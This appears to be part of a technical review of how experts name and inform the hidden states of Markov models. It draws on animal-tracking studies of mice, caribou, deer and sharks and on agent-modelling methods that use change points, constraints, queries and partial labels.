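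The prior on κ may be one reason for the gap. The researchers describe it as weakly informative, but the distribution they give has an average of 4 and puts the probability of a value above 100 at about one in 70 billion. The data can raise the estimate of κ, but under this prior it may have stayed well below the values that worked best for people. The researchers report that a range of other prior settings gave the same results, which counts against this explanation unless those priors also strongly favoured small values.

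## How reliable are names that experts give to states afterwards?

Biologists who study animal movement usually fit a model and then name its states. They look at each state's typical movements, or at video clips of it, and choose a name that fits what they know about the species. *Inferring behavioural states from tracking data with hidden Markov models* (Larue, Farr and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice but notes that few researchers check the names against independent observations. The few checks that exist are the best field evidence on how far to trust the names.

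### Keypoint-MoSeq and the syllables of mouse movement

Motion Sequencing (MoSeq) divides an animal's movement into short recurring units, such as rears, turns and pauses, which its developers call syllables. The original version needed a camera that measures depth. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to ordinary video by first using a neural network to track points on the body, such as the ears and nose.

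Each syllable is a latent state. Within it, the animal's pose in each video frame is a linear function of its pose in the previous three frames, plus noise, with coefficients specific to that syllable. A turn and a rear therefore differ in how the pose changes as well as in the pose itself. A sticky HDP prior controls the switching between syllables and does not fix their number in advance, though it cannot exceed 100. The model also estimates the error in each tracked point, because the points jitter even when the mouse is still. When the original MoSeq model was applied to these points, it treated the jitter as behaviour and switched states far too often.

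The researchers adjust κ until the median syllable lasts about 400 milliseconds, rather than learning it from the data. This duration matches the rhythm of sudden changes in a mouse's posture. They also ignore syllables with a frequency below 0.5%. For mice in an open arena, this left 25 syllables that people could easily tell apart. To name a syllable, a researcher can watch a grid of example clips in which a dot shows when the syllable starts and ends.

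There is good evidence that the boundaries between syllables are real. Motion sensors on the animals' heads recorded sudden changes when syllables began, and dopamine usually rose at the same moments in a brain area that helps select actions. But these measurements do not test whether the syllables' names are accurate.

Weinreb and colleagues compared the states found by keypoint-MoSeq with human annotations, using two public data sets in which people had marked the behaviour in every frame. One covered locomotion, rearing, face grooming and body grooming, and the other covered three social behaviours: mounting, investigation and attack. On both, keypoint-MoSeq agreed with the annotations better than three other methods that learn without labels, though Weinreb and colleagues call the advantage modest overall. On the social data, every fit of keypoint-MoSeq included at least one state specific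 to each of the three behaviours, while each of the other methods consistently found such a state for only one. An expert who looks for a state to call "attack" will therefore probably find one, but many states have no counterpart among the annotated behaviours.

Names also do not carry over easily from one set-up to another. The model had one state for turning with two-dimensional tracking but three with three-dimensional tracking, which differed in head position, and rearing went from one state to six. The time scale had a similar effect in fruit flies, where fast walking was six states, two or one, depending on κ. An expert can call the single state "walking", but needs words for parts of a stride to name six.

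*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes that learned states (syllables) do not necessarily match human labels, and trains a small neural network to convert them into six human categories, such as walking and resting. This required people to annotate 200 clips of 200 frames each. Like state matching, the score measures how much information the states contain about the categories, but it does not test whether an expert who saw only the states would name them correctly. *A study of animal action segmentation algorithms* (Blau and colleagues, 2024) also warns that a model trained without labels may not group the behaviours a researcher cares about. In its comparison, models trained with human labels separated the annotated behaviours better than keypoint-MoSeq did, which is unsurprising because they had seen examples.

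### Thirty-two names from 24 clips each

Ritter, Shipley and colleagues (2025), in *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, used keypoint-MoSeq to study how mice behave in company. They filmed 20 female mice alone in an arena and, four weeks later, in pairs. The model found 32 syllables above the 0.5% threshold. The researchers watched 24 clips of each syllable and named it after what most of the clips showed. They chose all the names before the analysis, so the results could not influence the names, and published their counts. The table gives some examples.

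| Name | Clips that fit | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| sniffing | 23 of 24 | 20 of the 23 were at the edges or corners of the box |
| dart forward | 20 of 24 | a quick start from a standstill, usually straight ahead |
| turn left | 17 of 24 | 8 of the 17 involved coming down from a rear |
| turn right and move | 16 of 24 | 7 of the 16 involved a rear |
| unclear contraction | 8 of 24 | the 8 showed a mouse coming down from a rear |

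Even one of the better names, "turn right and move", does not describe a third of the clips that the researchers watched. If those clips are a random sample, the name could fit between about 47% and 82% of all occurrences of the syllable. For "dart forward", the range is about 64% to 93%. The counts also somewhat overstate how well the names fit, because the researchers chose each name to fit the same clips that they then counted. A fairer test would use new clips, as Hoyle and colleagues used new documents to test topic names.

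"Turn left" may also combine two movements. The researchers suspected that coming down from a rear looked like a turn in the two-dimensional video. This is plausible because three-dimensional tracking split both turns and rears in the study by Weinreb and colleagues.

Other names don't distinguish between syllables that the model separates. Four syllables are called "turn right stationary" and differ only in the number at the end, so a reader has to go back to the videos to see how they differ. Seven names include the word "unclear", and these syllables make up about 16.5% of all bouts (a bout is one continuous occurrence of a syllable). "Unclear" is more useful than a confident guess, but it means that careful experts could not fully name a sizeable part of what the model found. The list also has no name for grooming, one of the easiest mouse behaviours to recognise, because the grooming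 syllables were mostly too rare to pass the threshold.

Some of the unclear syllables matter to the results, so they cannot be set aside. Eight of the 32 syllables became significantly more or less common when a second mouse was present. Only two of those eight, "rearing" and "unclear sniffing 2", also differed between times when the mice were in active contact and times when they were not.

Ritter and colleagues expected to find syllables, or sequences of them, that stood for social behaviours such as approaching another mouse or leaving it. When the distance between the mice changed by more than 200 millimetres in about a second, the mouse was nearly always performing a three-syllable sequence from one of two families. In both families the mouse turned and then moved forward, but it turned left in one and right in the other. The same sequences also occurred at other times, and they did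 not distinguish approaching from leaving.

The model described the movements of one mouse at a time, so its states did not include where the other mouse was. A mouse that turns left and runs forward is approaching if the other mouse is in front of it and leaving if the other mouse is behind. "Turn left, then dart forward" is a good name for such a sequence, but "approach" would often be wrong, however well the expert knew mice. The researchers suggest that modelling both animals' poses together might reveal social syllables, although this would need much more data because any particular combination of movements is rare.

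### Would another expert choose the same name?

The published table gives one name for each syllable, so it cannot show whether a second person would have chosen the same names. No study seems to have had several experts independently name the same discovered states. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which two people sort the same recordings into categories from a list. *Specific 50-kHz vocalizations are tightly linked to particular types of behavior* reports such a comparison for the movements and calls of young rats, *Big data approaches to bovine bioacoustics* for cattle calls, and *Capturing the songs of mice with an improved detection and classification method* for the ultrasonic calls of mice.

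| What two people classified | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rat behaviour | the study's behaviour categories | 92% |
| Rat calls | all call types | 36% |
| Rat calls | four similar types merged | 98% |
| Cattle calls | 9 broad types | 90% |
| Cattle calls | 48 narrow types | 71% |
| Mouse calls | 12 types | 80% |
| Mouse calls | 6 types | 84% |
| Mouse calls | 2 types | 92% |

People agree more often on broad categories throughout, partly because merging two categories can never reduce the percentage of agreement. The cattle study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is unrelated to the sticky parameter κ. It was 0.88 for the broad types and 0.70 for the narrow ones, so the finer distinctions seem to have been harder. In the mouse study, many disagreements were between types whose definitions depend on an arbitrary cut-off in duration or frequency.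 Experts would probably have similar trouble deciding whether a syllable is a "left turn" or a "short left turn", which are separate names in the table of 32.

Naming discovered states is harder than these tasks in that experts have no list to choose from and may use different words for the same thing. But they can also watch many examples before deciding, which makes naming easier. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide. Even a name that experts agree on could be wrong, since biologists with similar training may all make the same mistaken assumption about what a pattern of movement means.

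### Caribou with cameras on their collars

A common assumption is that an animal taking short, winding steps is feeding or resting, and that one taking long, straight steps is travelling. Pohle and colleagues interpreted the states of their muskox in much the same way. Larue and colleagues tested the assumption on 81 female caribou, 30 from a herd in Alaska and Yukon and 51 from a herd in northern Quebec. The caribou wore collars that recorded their positions and filmed a 9- or 10-second clip every 20 minutes during daylight. Trained observers classified the behaviour in about 69,000 of the clips.

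The researchers fitted HMMs to the positions alone, using the distance between successive positions and the change in direction. They chose the number of states themselves, either two or three. They named the states "stationary" and "travelling" in the two-state models, and added "foraging" in the three-state models for steps of medium length with some turning. They repeated the analysis with positions 20, 60 and 120 minutes apart for the Alaskan herd, and 60 and 120 minutes apart for the Quebec herd. In each case they compared the name of the state with what the clip showed at the start of the step.

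The two-state model with positions every 20 minutes matched the most clips, 73.6%, and the other two-state models matched at least 61%. The three-state models did worse. With positions every two hours, they matched 41.8% of clips for the Alaskan herd and 40.5% for the Quebec herd. Picking one of the three names at random would be right a third of the time.

These averages hide large differences between the names. In the Alaskan herd's three-state model with 20-minute intervals, "stationary" described its state well. Only 0.5% of the clips in that state showed a caribou travelling and 7.7% showed one eating, while 54.2% showed one chewing the cud. But with two-hour intervals, 42.8% of the clips in the "stationary" state showed eating.

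"Foraging" was the least successful name. The state included clips of all the other behaviours, though very few of napping, and it overlapped considerably in content with "travelling" even at 20-minute intervals. Caribou eat while standing and while walking, so step length is a poor guide to whether they are eating.

The names also changed with the sampling interval. When the researchers compared models of the same animals at the same positions, the state's name differed between intervals in 20.9% of cases on average for two states and 46% for three. In the Alaskan herd, the average spell of "foraging" lasted 75 minutes with positions every 20 minutes and 733 minutes with positions every two hours. The caribou's habits were the same, but the model cannot detect short spells with two-hour intervals, so its "foraging" state covers a different and much longer mixture of activities.

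Not all mismatches are naming errors. A state describes the whole step, but a nine-second clip covers less than 1% of a 20-minute step and about 0.1% of a two-hour step, so a caribou resting in the clip may spend most of the step eating. Larue and colleagues therefore call their study a partial validation. They also used deliberately simple models, to show what can go wrong. Their comparison is still relevant to practice, because biologists often colour the points on a map by state and interpret them as places where the animal was feeding or resting. If the name is wrong at the start of the step, the map shows the behaviour in the wrong place.

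Part of a model's score depends on how people define the reference behaviours. In the Quebec herd, an observer could record a caribou as both walking and eating in the same clip. The researchers counted such clips as "travelling" when testing the two-state models and as "foraging" when testing the three-state ones, and both rules are reasonable.

States may be easier to name correctly in other species. Larue and colleagues found at least as much mismatch as earlier studies of seabirds, lions and bats, and suggest that caribou in summer are a difficult case because their different activities involve similar movements. The low scores are therefore a reason to test names for each species and sampling interval, but they don't show how often biologists are wrong in general.

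### Names for purposes

A camera can record an animal eating, but biologists are often more interested in what the animal is trying to do, such as find a mate. In *Caution is warranted when using animal space-use and movement*, Buderman, Gingery and colleagues (2021) tested whether movement models can detect this in white-tailed deer in Pennsylvania. They had hourly positions for both males and females, so they could tell when a male and a female were together. They counted an encounter when the two stayed within 100 metres of each other, on average, for at least two consecutive positions. This gave 27 encounters between five males and seven females, lasting an average of 7.9 hours. A stricter definition, which also required the two deer to move in a similar way, left 18.

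The researchers then fitted HMMs with two and three states to the males' movements alone, as a biologist with collars on only one sex would have to do. The models often split a single encounter between several states, and the main state differed from one encounter to another. If being with a possible mate had its own pattern of movement, most positions in most encounters would have fallen into the same state. Analysing the early, peak and late parts of the breeding season separately did not help. No state could accurately be named "with a mate", although a biologist who had only the males' tracks might well have given one of them that name.

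The sample is small, and closeness does not prove that the deer mated or tried to. But the males did not move in a consistently different way when a female was near, and that result does not depend on knowing their motives. Buderman and colleagues point out that recording positions more often would not help if the movements really are the same. They recommend additional evidence, such as conception dates, direct observation or video.

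The most reliable names across these studies describe movements that the model's own data record, such as "dart forward", or "stationary" at 20-minute intervals. The names that failed depended on facts missing from the data, such as whether a caribou was chewing, where the second mouse was, or whether a female deer was nearby. Reliability therefore depends on what the sensors record as well as on the kind of name. Names for purposes are more likely to fail because no collar or camera records a purpose directly, and animals with the same aim may move in different ways.

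The timing of a state can sometimes support its name indirectly. Heerah, Woillez and colleagues (2017), in *Coupling spectral analysis and hidden Markov models*, analysed about a year of depth records from each of 40 European sea bass. Their model used the fishes' daily and tidal rhythms and activity levels. The states occurred at similar times of year in different fish, so the researchers suggest that the states probably relate to feeding, migrating and spawning. Earlier studies had shown that sea bass tend to feed near the coast in summer and spawn in the open sea in winter. This seasonal match makes the names plausible for the population, but it cannot show whether a particular fish in the winter state was spawning.

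Another option is not to name the states at all. Gayford, Pearse and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the behavioural consequences of shark ecotourism*, filmed whale sharks from a drone off the Mexican coast. They made 39 short videos, 20 of them with a swimmer who behaved like a tourist, and fitted an HMM with three states:

- State 1: slow, direct movement, as when a shark moves between feeding areas;
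- State 2: fast movement with sharp turns, as when a shark escapes or avoids something;
- State 3: intermediate movement, which could be either resting or feeding at the surface.

The researchers identified the states only by number, to avoid controversy over subjective terms, and described their interpretations as hypotheses. This was sensible because, for example, labelling State 3 "resting" would lead to very different conclusions about the effects of tourism than labelling it "feeding".

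However, they did not keep to the decision. In the abstract, they say that ecotourism makes sharks more likely to be in a "disturbed behavioural state", and they describe State 2 the same way in the discussion. They had found that State 2 was more common when a swimmer was present. This is some evidence for the name, because disturbance is one likely reason for fast, erratic movement near a person. But other explanations are possible, such as tracking errors, which could also have looked like sudden turns because the researchers had not smoothed the tracks used in the HMM. The original MoSeq model similarly treated jitter as behaviour.

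The name also affected how Gayford and colleagues interpreted their other results. Their discussion is inconsistent about whether swimmers made sharks more or less likely to leave State 2. Where they report that sharks left more readily, they attribute this to a return to normal after escaping a threat, and rule out relaxation. If both staying in the state and leaving it count as signs of disturbance, these transitions can't show whether the name is right. They still recommend a review of the minimum distance between swimmers and sharks. That may be a wise precaution, but a separate measure of stress would be a better test of whether State 2 means disturbance. They note that nobody had yet studied the physiology of stress in sharks in relation to ecotourism.

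## What can an expert contribute before anyone knows what the states are?

The biologists who named mouse syllables and caribou movements did so after a model had found the states. An expert can also help earlier, while a nonparametric algorithm is still working out which states exist. Unhelkar explains in the 2020 thesis that nobody can label the steps of a trace when the set of latent states is unknown, but people may still be able to supply change points, the moments at which the latent state switches. Someone who watches the passenger on the transit line can notice that something changed at A without knowing whether the passenger had gone there to work, to shop or to meet a friend.

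Unhelkar and Shah have used three kinds of information that don't require a list of states. Experts can give their 2019 method change points in particular traces and general rules about where the latent state can change. In their 2018 method, experts answer yes-or-no questions.

### Reports that something changed

For each step of an annotated trace, the expert reports whether the latent state stayed the same (c = 1) or changed (c = 0). The model treats this report as one more observation, which is correct with probability pc.

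The 2019 algorithm uses variational inference. It estimates the latent state at each step from forward messages, which summarise the evidence up to that step, and backward messages, which summarise the evidence after it. For every pair of successive latent states, it multiplies the probability of the transition by the probability of the agent's action. If there is a change-point report, it also multiplies by pc for pairs that agree with the report and by 1 − pc for pairs that contradict it.

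Suppose the passenger arrives at A in state 1, and the model currently gives a probability of 0.2 to a switch to state 2. With pc = 0.9, a report has the following effect:

| Expert's report | Factor for staying | Factor for switching | Probability of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "changed" (c = 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| "no change" (c = 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

These figures leave out the passenger's next moves, which the algorithm also uses. The revised probabilities then contribute to the transition counts for arriving at A. After several reports of a change at A, the model predicts one there even in traces that nobody annotated.

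The factor depends only on whether two successive states are the same, so it works however the algorithm numbers them. For the same reason, it doesn't identify which state the agent has entered. If an expert correctly marks three changes in a trace, the trace has four segments, each in a different state from the one before. There are still five ways to group the segments by state, from two alternating states (1 2 1 2) to four different ones (1 2 3 4). The algorithm has to infer the right grouping from the agent's actions.

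An expert may know that two distant segments belong together, and other nonparametric models can use that knowledge. *Nonparametric Mixture of Gaussian Processes with Constraints* (Ross and Dy, 2013) aims to find unknown types of lung disease by grouping patients whose lungs respond in similar ways to age and smoking. The number of groups is left open, and a doctor or geneticist can specify that two patients belong in the same group (a must-link constraint) or in different groups (a cannot-link constraint) without saying what the groups are. Similarly, an expert could say that the passenger's Monday and Tuesday morning journeys have the same purpose.

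Each of these constraints has a weight w between 0 and 1 that represents the expert's confidence. Satisfying a constraint multiplies the relative probability of a grouping by e^w, which is at most about 2.7. A change-point report with pc = 0.9 has more influence because it favours sequences that agree with it by nine to one.

Ross and Dy tested the model on artificial points from two overlapping curves and from two intertwined spirals. Without constraints, it often found a grouping that fit the points reasonably well but was not the intended one. Adding constraints clearly improved the results. But Ross and Dy took the constraints from the known correct grouping and favoured particularly helpful pairs, such as points close together but on different curves. A doctor would have to recognise such pairs without knowing the correct grouping.

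### Rules about where the state can change

An expert may also know something about the agent in general. For example, a transport planner might say that passengers on this line hardly ever change their destination at C. This is partial knowledge of the transition function Tx, and it applies to every trace.

In principle, an expert's knowledge belongs in the prior, but Unhelkar points out that priors of the usual form cannot express much of what an expert might know. A special prior would often require deriving a new learning algorithm, which a robot's developer may not be able to do. Unhelkar and Shah's alternative, constrained variational inference, leaves the prior unchanged and restricts the solutions the algorithm can return.

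For each row of the transition table, the algorithm's answer is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters λ(1), λ(2) and so on, one for each possible next state. These behave like counts, so the expected probability of state k is λ(k) divided by the sum of them all. If the expert knows that this probability is θk, the algorithm must satisfy

λ(k) = θk · Σλ(i).

Suppose that without constraints, the parameters for leaving C in state 1 would be 6, 3 and 1, which gives a 0.6 probability of staying in state 1. If the expert says this probability is 0.9, those parameters are ruled out, but 9, 0.75 and 0.25 are allowed, as are 18, 1.5 and 0.5. The algorithm searches the permitted sets for the one whose distribution is closest to the unconstrained answer. This search is numerical, whereas an unconstrained row only requires adding counts, so the algorithm runs it only for rows the expert has mentioned.

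An expert who cannot give an exact probability can give a minimum, a maximum, or the ratio between two probabilities. All four kinds of statement can also constrain the policy, for instance to specify that passengers almost never wait at C.

Some of these rules still require a list of states. Unhelkar gives the example of a worker who, after reaching one goal, is equally likely to choose either of two others. A developer can enter this rule only after deciding which state number stands for which goal. The rule "The destination does not change at C" doesn't require that decision, because it limits the probability of leaving in the same way for every state. Before the states have names, an expert can therefore contribute rules that hold for all of them, but not rules about a particular one.

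Rules like these can decide between models that produce the same traces. Alice and the three-state Bob make the same journeys, but only Bob's intention changes at C, so an expert who rules out changes at C has chosen Alice's model. If the passenger is actually Bob, further journeys will not reveal the mistake. The algorithm has no equivalent of pc for a constraint, so it must satisfy the rule whatever the traces show. An expert who is only fairly sure should give a looser limit, such as a minimum of 0.7 instead of 0.95.

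### What the inputs achieved in simulation

Unhelkar and Shah tested both inputs on two simulated agents. One moves along a line of five positions and turns round at the ends, much like the passenger. Each trial had five 20-step traces. The simulated expert supplied change points for two of them, with pc = 0.9, and constraints for a randomly chosen part of the line where the agent never changed its goal.

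The other agent is a police car on a highway. It drives normally until two other cars seem to be racing, then pursues one of them until it catches that car. The observer can see the police car's lane and its distance from other cars, but not whether it is in pursuit. Lane and distance together give 200 possible situations. These traces had 40 steps.

The table gives averages over 25 trials, as reported in Unhelkar's thesis. State error is the share of steps assigned the wrong latent state after state matching. The other rows give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they match exactly.

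| | Traces only | With change points | With constraints | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line: state error, training traces | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Line: state error, new traces | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Line: transitions | 2.01 | 1.38 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Line: policy | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Line: starting distribution | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Highway: state error, training traces | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
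| Highway: state error, new traces | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Highway: transitions | 2.11 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Highway: policy | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Highway: starting distribution | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.58 |

On the line, learning from the traces alone gave an error of 0.51. The agent spends about half of its time heading for each end, so a model that ignored the latent state and used a single state would have about the same error. With both inputs, the model was right on 87% of steps, and almost as often on new traces.

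On the line, the two inputs together reduced the state error by more than the sum of their separate effects, probably because the constraints help the model to filter out false reports. An agent that goes straight from one end to the other changes its goal about five times in 20 steps. With pc = 0.9, the expert's reports for such a trace contain on average 4.5 real changes and 1.5 false ones. If the constraints rule out a goal change in the middle of the line, the model can disregard a false report there.

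On the highway, change points reduced the state error much more than constraints did. Adding constraints to the change points lowered the state error only from 0.36 to 0.35, but the constraints also reduced the transition error from 1.12 to 0.64. Neither input contained information about the policy, but it improved in both tasks because a model that assigns more steps to the right state also counts the actions in that state more accurately.

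The starting distribution did not improve consistently. Change points made it slightly worse in both tasks. This is not surprising, since they don't directly indicate which state a trace starts in. Five traces also contain only five starting states, so this part of the model has very little data.

All of this help came from a simulated expert with access to the true model. A program generated the change points from the true sequence of states and added random errors to them. The constraints on the line were always correct, so the experiments don't show what happens when one is wrong. The results therefore show that the algorithm can make good use of accurate information, but not that real experts have it or can express it in this form.

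The inputs did not produce names for the states either. Even in the model with an error of 0.13, the states are labelled only 1 and 2. A human expert who marks a change at A will often have a reason in mind, such as "she has finished work", that contains a name for the state. The algorithm does not use that reason and records only c = 0. Writing the reasons down would help a researcher label the states later.

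### Questions with yes-or-no answers

In the 2018 report, Unhelkar and Shah let the observer choose what to ask, and the agent itself answers. Every question has the form "Can the latent state change when you take action a in situation s?" The observer works as follows:

1. It takes 20 candidate models from the sampler and weights each by how well it fits the traces.
2. For each candidate, it lists the combinations of situation and action at which the latent state can change, which means roughly those where the probability of staying in the same state is below 0.9.
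3. It picks the question whose answer should leave the least uncertainty about which candidate is right.
4. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then picks the next question.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. It is zero when only one candidate is possible, and it equals ln n, the natural logarithm of n, when n candidates are equally likely. For a question q with answer r, the expected entropy afterwards is

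H(M|q) = −Σ Pr(M, r) ln Pr(M|r),

where the sum runs over both answers and all candidate models M. With four equally likely candidates, the entropy starts at ln 4, or 1.386. Three possible questions might compare like this:

| Can the state change when the passenger... | Candidates that imply "yes" | Candidates that imply "no" | Expected entropy after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes left from B? | 2 | 2 | 0.693 |
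| goes left from D? | 1 | 3 | 0.824 |
| waits at E? | 0 | 4 | 1.386 |

The question about B leaves two candidates whatever the answer, so the remaining entropy is ln 2. The question about D has a one in four chance of identifying the right candidate and otherwise leaves three, so the expected entropy is ¾ × ln 3. This is higher than ln 2, so the observer asks about B. A second question can then separate the last two candidates, for a total of two questions. Starting with D would take 2.25 on average. Asking about waiting at E would not help, because all four candidates imply the same answer.

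Unhelkar and Shah first tested how well this method picks questions. They simulated passengers on the transit line and included the true model among the candidates. Over ten trials, the observer needed an average of 1.7 questions to identify it, compared with 3.0 when it asked at random. Twenty equally likely candidates would require more than four questions on average, even if chosen optimally, so the traces had probably already narrowed the candidates.

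In practice, the true model may not be among the candidates. If an answer eliminates all of them, the observer runs the sampler again with the answers so far as constraints. In a more realistic test, the observer drew new candidates after every answer and could ask four questions. The final model got an average of 1.6 combinations of station and action wrong, compared with 4.7 without questions. For the simulated robot that carries heavy parts, the error fell from 7.1 to 4.1. Most of that improvement came from the first two questions, which reduced the error by more than 40%.

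The error score counts the same combinations that the questions ask about, so four truthful answers can correct up to four of them directly. Errors fell by 3.1 and 3.0, so the answers themselves may account for most of the reduction. To find out whether the questions also improve the rest of the model, the researchers would have had to score the policy or the sequence of latent states, as they did in 2019.

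The simulated agents also answered perfectly. The method treats every answer as certain, so a single wrong one permanently eliminates the true model. A real passenger could easily give such an answer without being careless. If asked whether her plans can change at C, she might truthfully say yes because they change there once in 50 journeys. The observer's list leaves out anything that rare, so her "yes" would remove the models that describe her best. A version of pc for answers would make the method safer but require more questions.

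### How well can people supply this information?

No published study seems to have asked people for change points, constraints or answers while an algorithm was learning an AMM with an unknown set of states. Unhelkar's thesis includes a test on recordings of people making sandwiches, but the possible intents were known in advance. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Unhelkar and colleagues, 2019) concentrated on reducing the number of labels a developer has to provide. The thesis leaves to future work a system that chooses which general rules to ask an expert about.

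The nearest field example of constraints is the study of diseased oryx, where the researchers ruled out recovery and allowed infection to begin only at rest. But they could write these rules only because they had already decided what the states stood for.

There is much more evidence on change points, though from other kinds of data. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020), five people marked the changes in each time series. Four of the series had known change points. In 17 of the 20 judgements on these, the person marked the change within three steps of the right place, and in the other three they marked no change. All five people marked no changes in a series that had none. Series with seasonal patterns were the hardest.

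Professionals often agree with one another too. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts look for sudden changes in 1,500 series of performance measurements from large software systems. Agreement among the experts was high, with some subjectivity, although earlier studies had described experts in this field as inconsistent.

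*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) reports on eleven annotators and 174 series. Their average agreement was 0.76, where 1 means everyone marked the same changes. But some annotators marked only one or two changes per series on average, and others as many as 14. Marks up to five steps apart also counted as the same. That margin would be very generous for an agent model, because the passenger crosses the whole line in four moves.

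These people were looking at the measurements that changed. An expert on agents has to judge changes that nobody can see, which is probably harder. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence that such a change happened. Psychologists ask people to watch films of everyday activities and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* reports that viewers in earlier studies pressed at similar moments, and it scores each viewer against the whole group. A viewer can score well by noticing the same visible events as everyone else, even if the person in the film changed plans at some other time.

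The number of changes people mark also depends on the instructions. In *IBES*, participants divided a video about a notebook into 4.6 segments on average when asked for coarse units and 12.0 when asked for fine ones. For a video about a pump, the averages were 6.1 and 18.1. Both ways of dividing a video are valid, but if the latent states follow the fine units, a coarse annotator will miss about two thirds of the changes in the notebook video, and the model will treat each missed change as evidence that nothing changed. Researchers therefore need to tell the expert what size of unit they want, which means deciding something about the states before discovering them.

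Another difficulty is that people tend to mark changes late, whereas the change-point model assumes that errors occur at random steps. *The Hippocampal Film Editor*, a study in which 16 people marked events in films, subtracted 0.9 seconds from every button press to allow for reaction time. If a robot records a worker's movements ten times a second, an uncorrected delay of this length marks the change nine steps late.

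A report that comes one step late can mislead the model. The passenger's goal changes when she arrives at A, but an onlooker may notice only when she boards the train back to B. The onlooker then makes two errors, reporting no change at the first step and a change at the second. With pc = 0.9, these two reports are 81 times as probable if the goal changed at the later step. The passenger's actions don't correct the mistake, because a model in which state 1 means "go left, but go right at A" predicts every move just as well. If an expert later named this state "heading for A", the name would also cover the step at which she leaves A.

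Researchers could at least estimate how reliable their experts are instead of assuming a value for pc. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a version of the HMM that learns each annotator's error rates together with the true sequence, mainly from how the annotators agree and disagree. The same approach could work for change points, with "changed" and "no change" as the two labels. But the basic method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If all of them notice the passenger's new direction only when she leaves A, they will agree, and the method will rate them as accurate.

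## What is gained and lost when experts fix the labels in advance?

Change points, general rules and yes-or-no answers improve a model without naming its states. Since 2022, Unhelkar's group at Rice University has mostly relied on an expert to list and name the possible latent states before learning starts, and on someone to label the state at every step in some of the traces. The algorithm then learns from the labelled and unlabelled traces together, which is called semi-supervision.

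For the passenger on the transit line, the list might be "to A" and "to E", and a researcher might ask her where she was going on a quarter of her journeys. Her answers show which state number stands for which destination. Labels can also settle questions that more traces cannot. Alice and the three-state Bob make identical journeys, but a journey labelled "inbound" as far as C and "outbound" after it is evidence for Bob's model. A journey can be labelled this way only if the expert's list contains those words.

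### Several hidden factors at once

A rescue worker may be tired and in a hurry at the same time. The AMM has a single latent state, so it needs a separate value for every combination of the two. *Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single state with a list of factors, x = (x₁, x₂, …), each with its own values. Two levels of urgency and three of fatigue make six combinations, but the expert has to name only five values. Adding two levels of trust makes twelve combinations, with seven values to name. The main benefit is that the expert has fewer values to name, because the policy still has separate action probabilities for every combination in every situation.

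In the Factorial AMM, the expert names the factors and also specifies their values, the starting distribution bx and the transition function Tx, which describes how a factor such as urgency or fatigue changes over time. The model then learns only the policy, whereas the infinite AMM has to learn all of these and the number of states.

The algorithm uses variational inference and alternates between two steps. It estimates the latent state at each step of the unlabelled traces with forward and backward messages, then updates the policy by counting actions. For each situation s and latent state x, the count for action a is

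λ(a) = ρ(a) + expected number of times the agent took action a in s and x,

where ρ(a) comes from the prior. A labelled step enters this sum as a certainty, with a probability of one for the labelled state and zero for all others. An inferred step enters with whatever probabilities the messages give it.

Suppose the passenger goes right from C on three journeys. One is labelled "to E", and the algorithm gives the other two probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 of being "to E". The count for going right in "to E" rises by 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.1, and the count for going right in "to A" rises by the remaining 0.9. In the next round, the new policy changes the 0.7 and the 0.4, but the 1 never changes. A few labelled traces can therefore fix the meaning of a state while many unlabelled ones add detail. But a mistaken label stays in the wrong count permanently, because the method has no equivalent of pc, the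 allowance for errors in change-point reports.

### What a quarter of the labels achieved

Orlov-Savko and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- In RoadWorld, a pedestrian walks to one of two bus stops. The hidden factors are the preferred stop and the preferred side of the road, and neither changes during a trace.
- In BoxWorld, a rescue worker collects first-aid kits in an area with radioactive patches. The hidden factors are urgency and fatigue. An urgent worker ignores the radiation, and a tired one chooses less carefully.
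- In TeamBoxWorld, the worker can also send a drone, which succeeds 80% of the time. The hidden factors are fatigue and trust in the drone, and urgency stays low throughout.

No test therefore combined urgency, fatigue and trust. Each test used 100 training traces, with none, a quarter or all of them labelled. The table gives the error in the inferred latent states on 100 new traces, averaged over five trials.

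| Task | No labels | A quarter labelled | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadWorld | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BoxWorld, constant factors | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| BoxWorld, changing factors | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| TeamBoxWorld, changing factors | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In every task, labelling a quarter of the traces brought at least three quarters of the improvement from full labelling. The real benefit of labels is probably larger than the table shows, because the scores without labels rely on state matching, which an observer in the field cannot do.

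More labels would not remove the remaining errors in BoxWorld and TeamBoxWorld, since the model makes them even when every training trace has labels. One likely reason is how the simulation defines fatigue. The worker picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/f), where Q is the action's value and f is the level of fatigue. If the best action has a value of 2 and the only alternative has a value of 1, the worker picks the best one 88% of the time at f = 0.5 and 62% of the time at f = 2. A good choice is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely from a fresh worker as from a tired one, so an observer needs many choices to tell them apart, and fatigue may change before the observer has seen enough.

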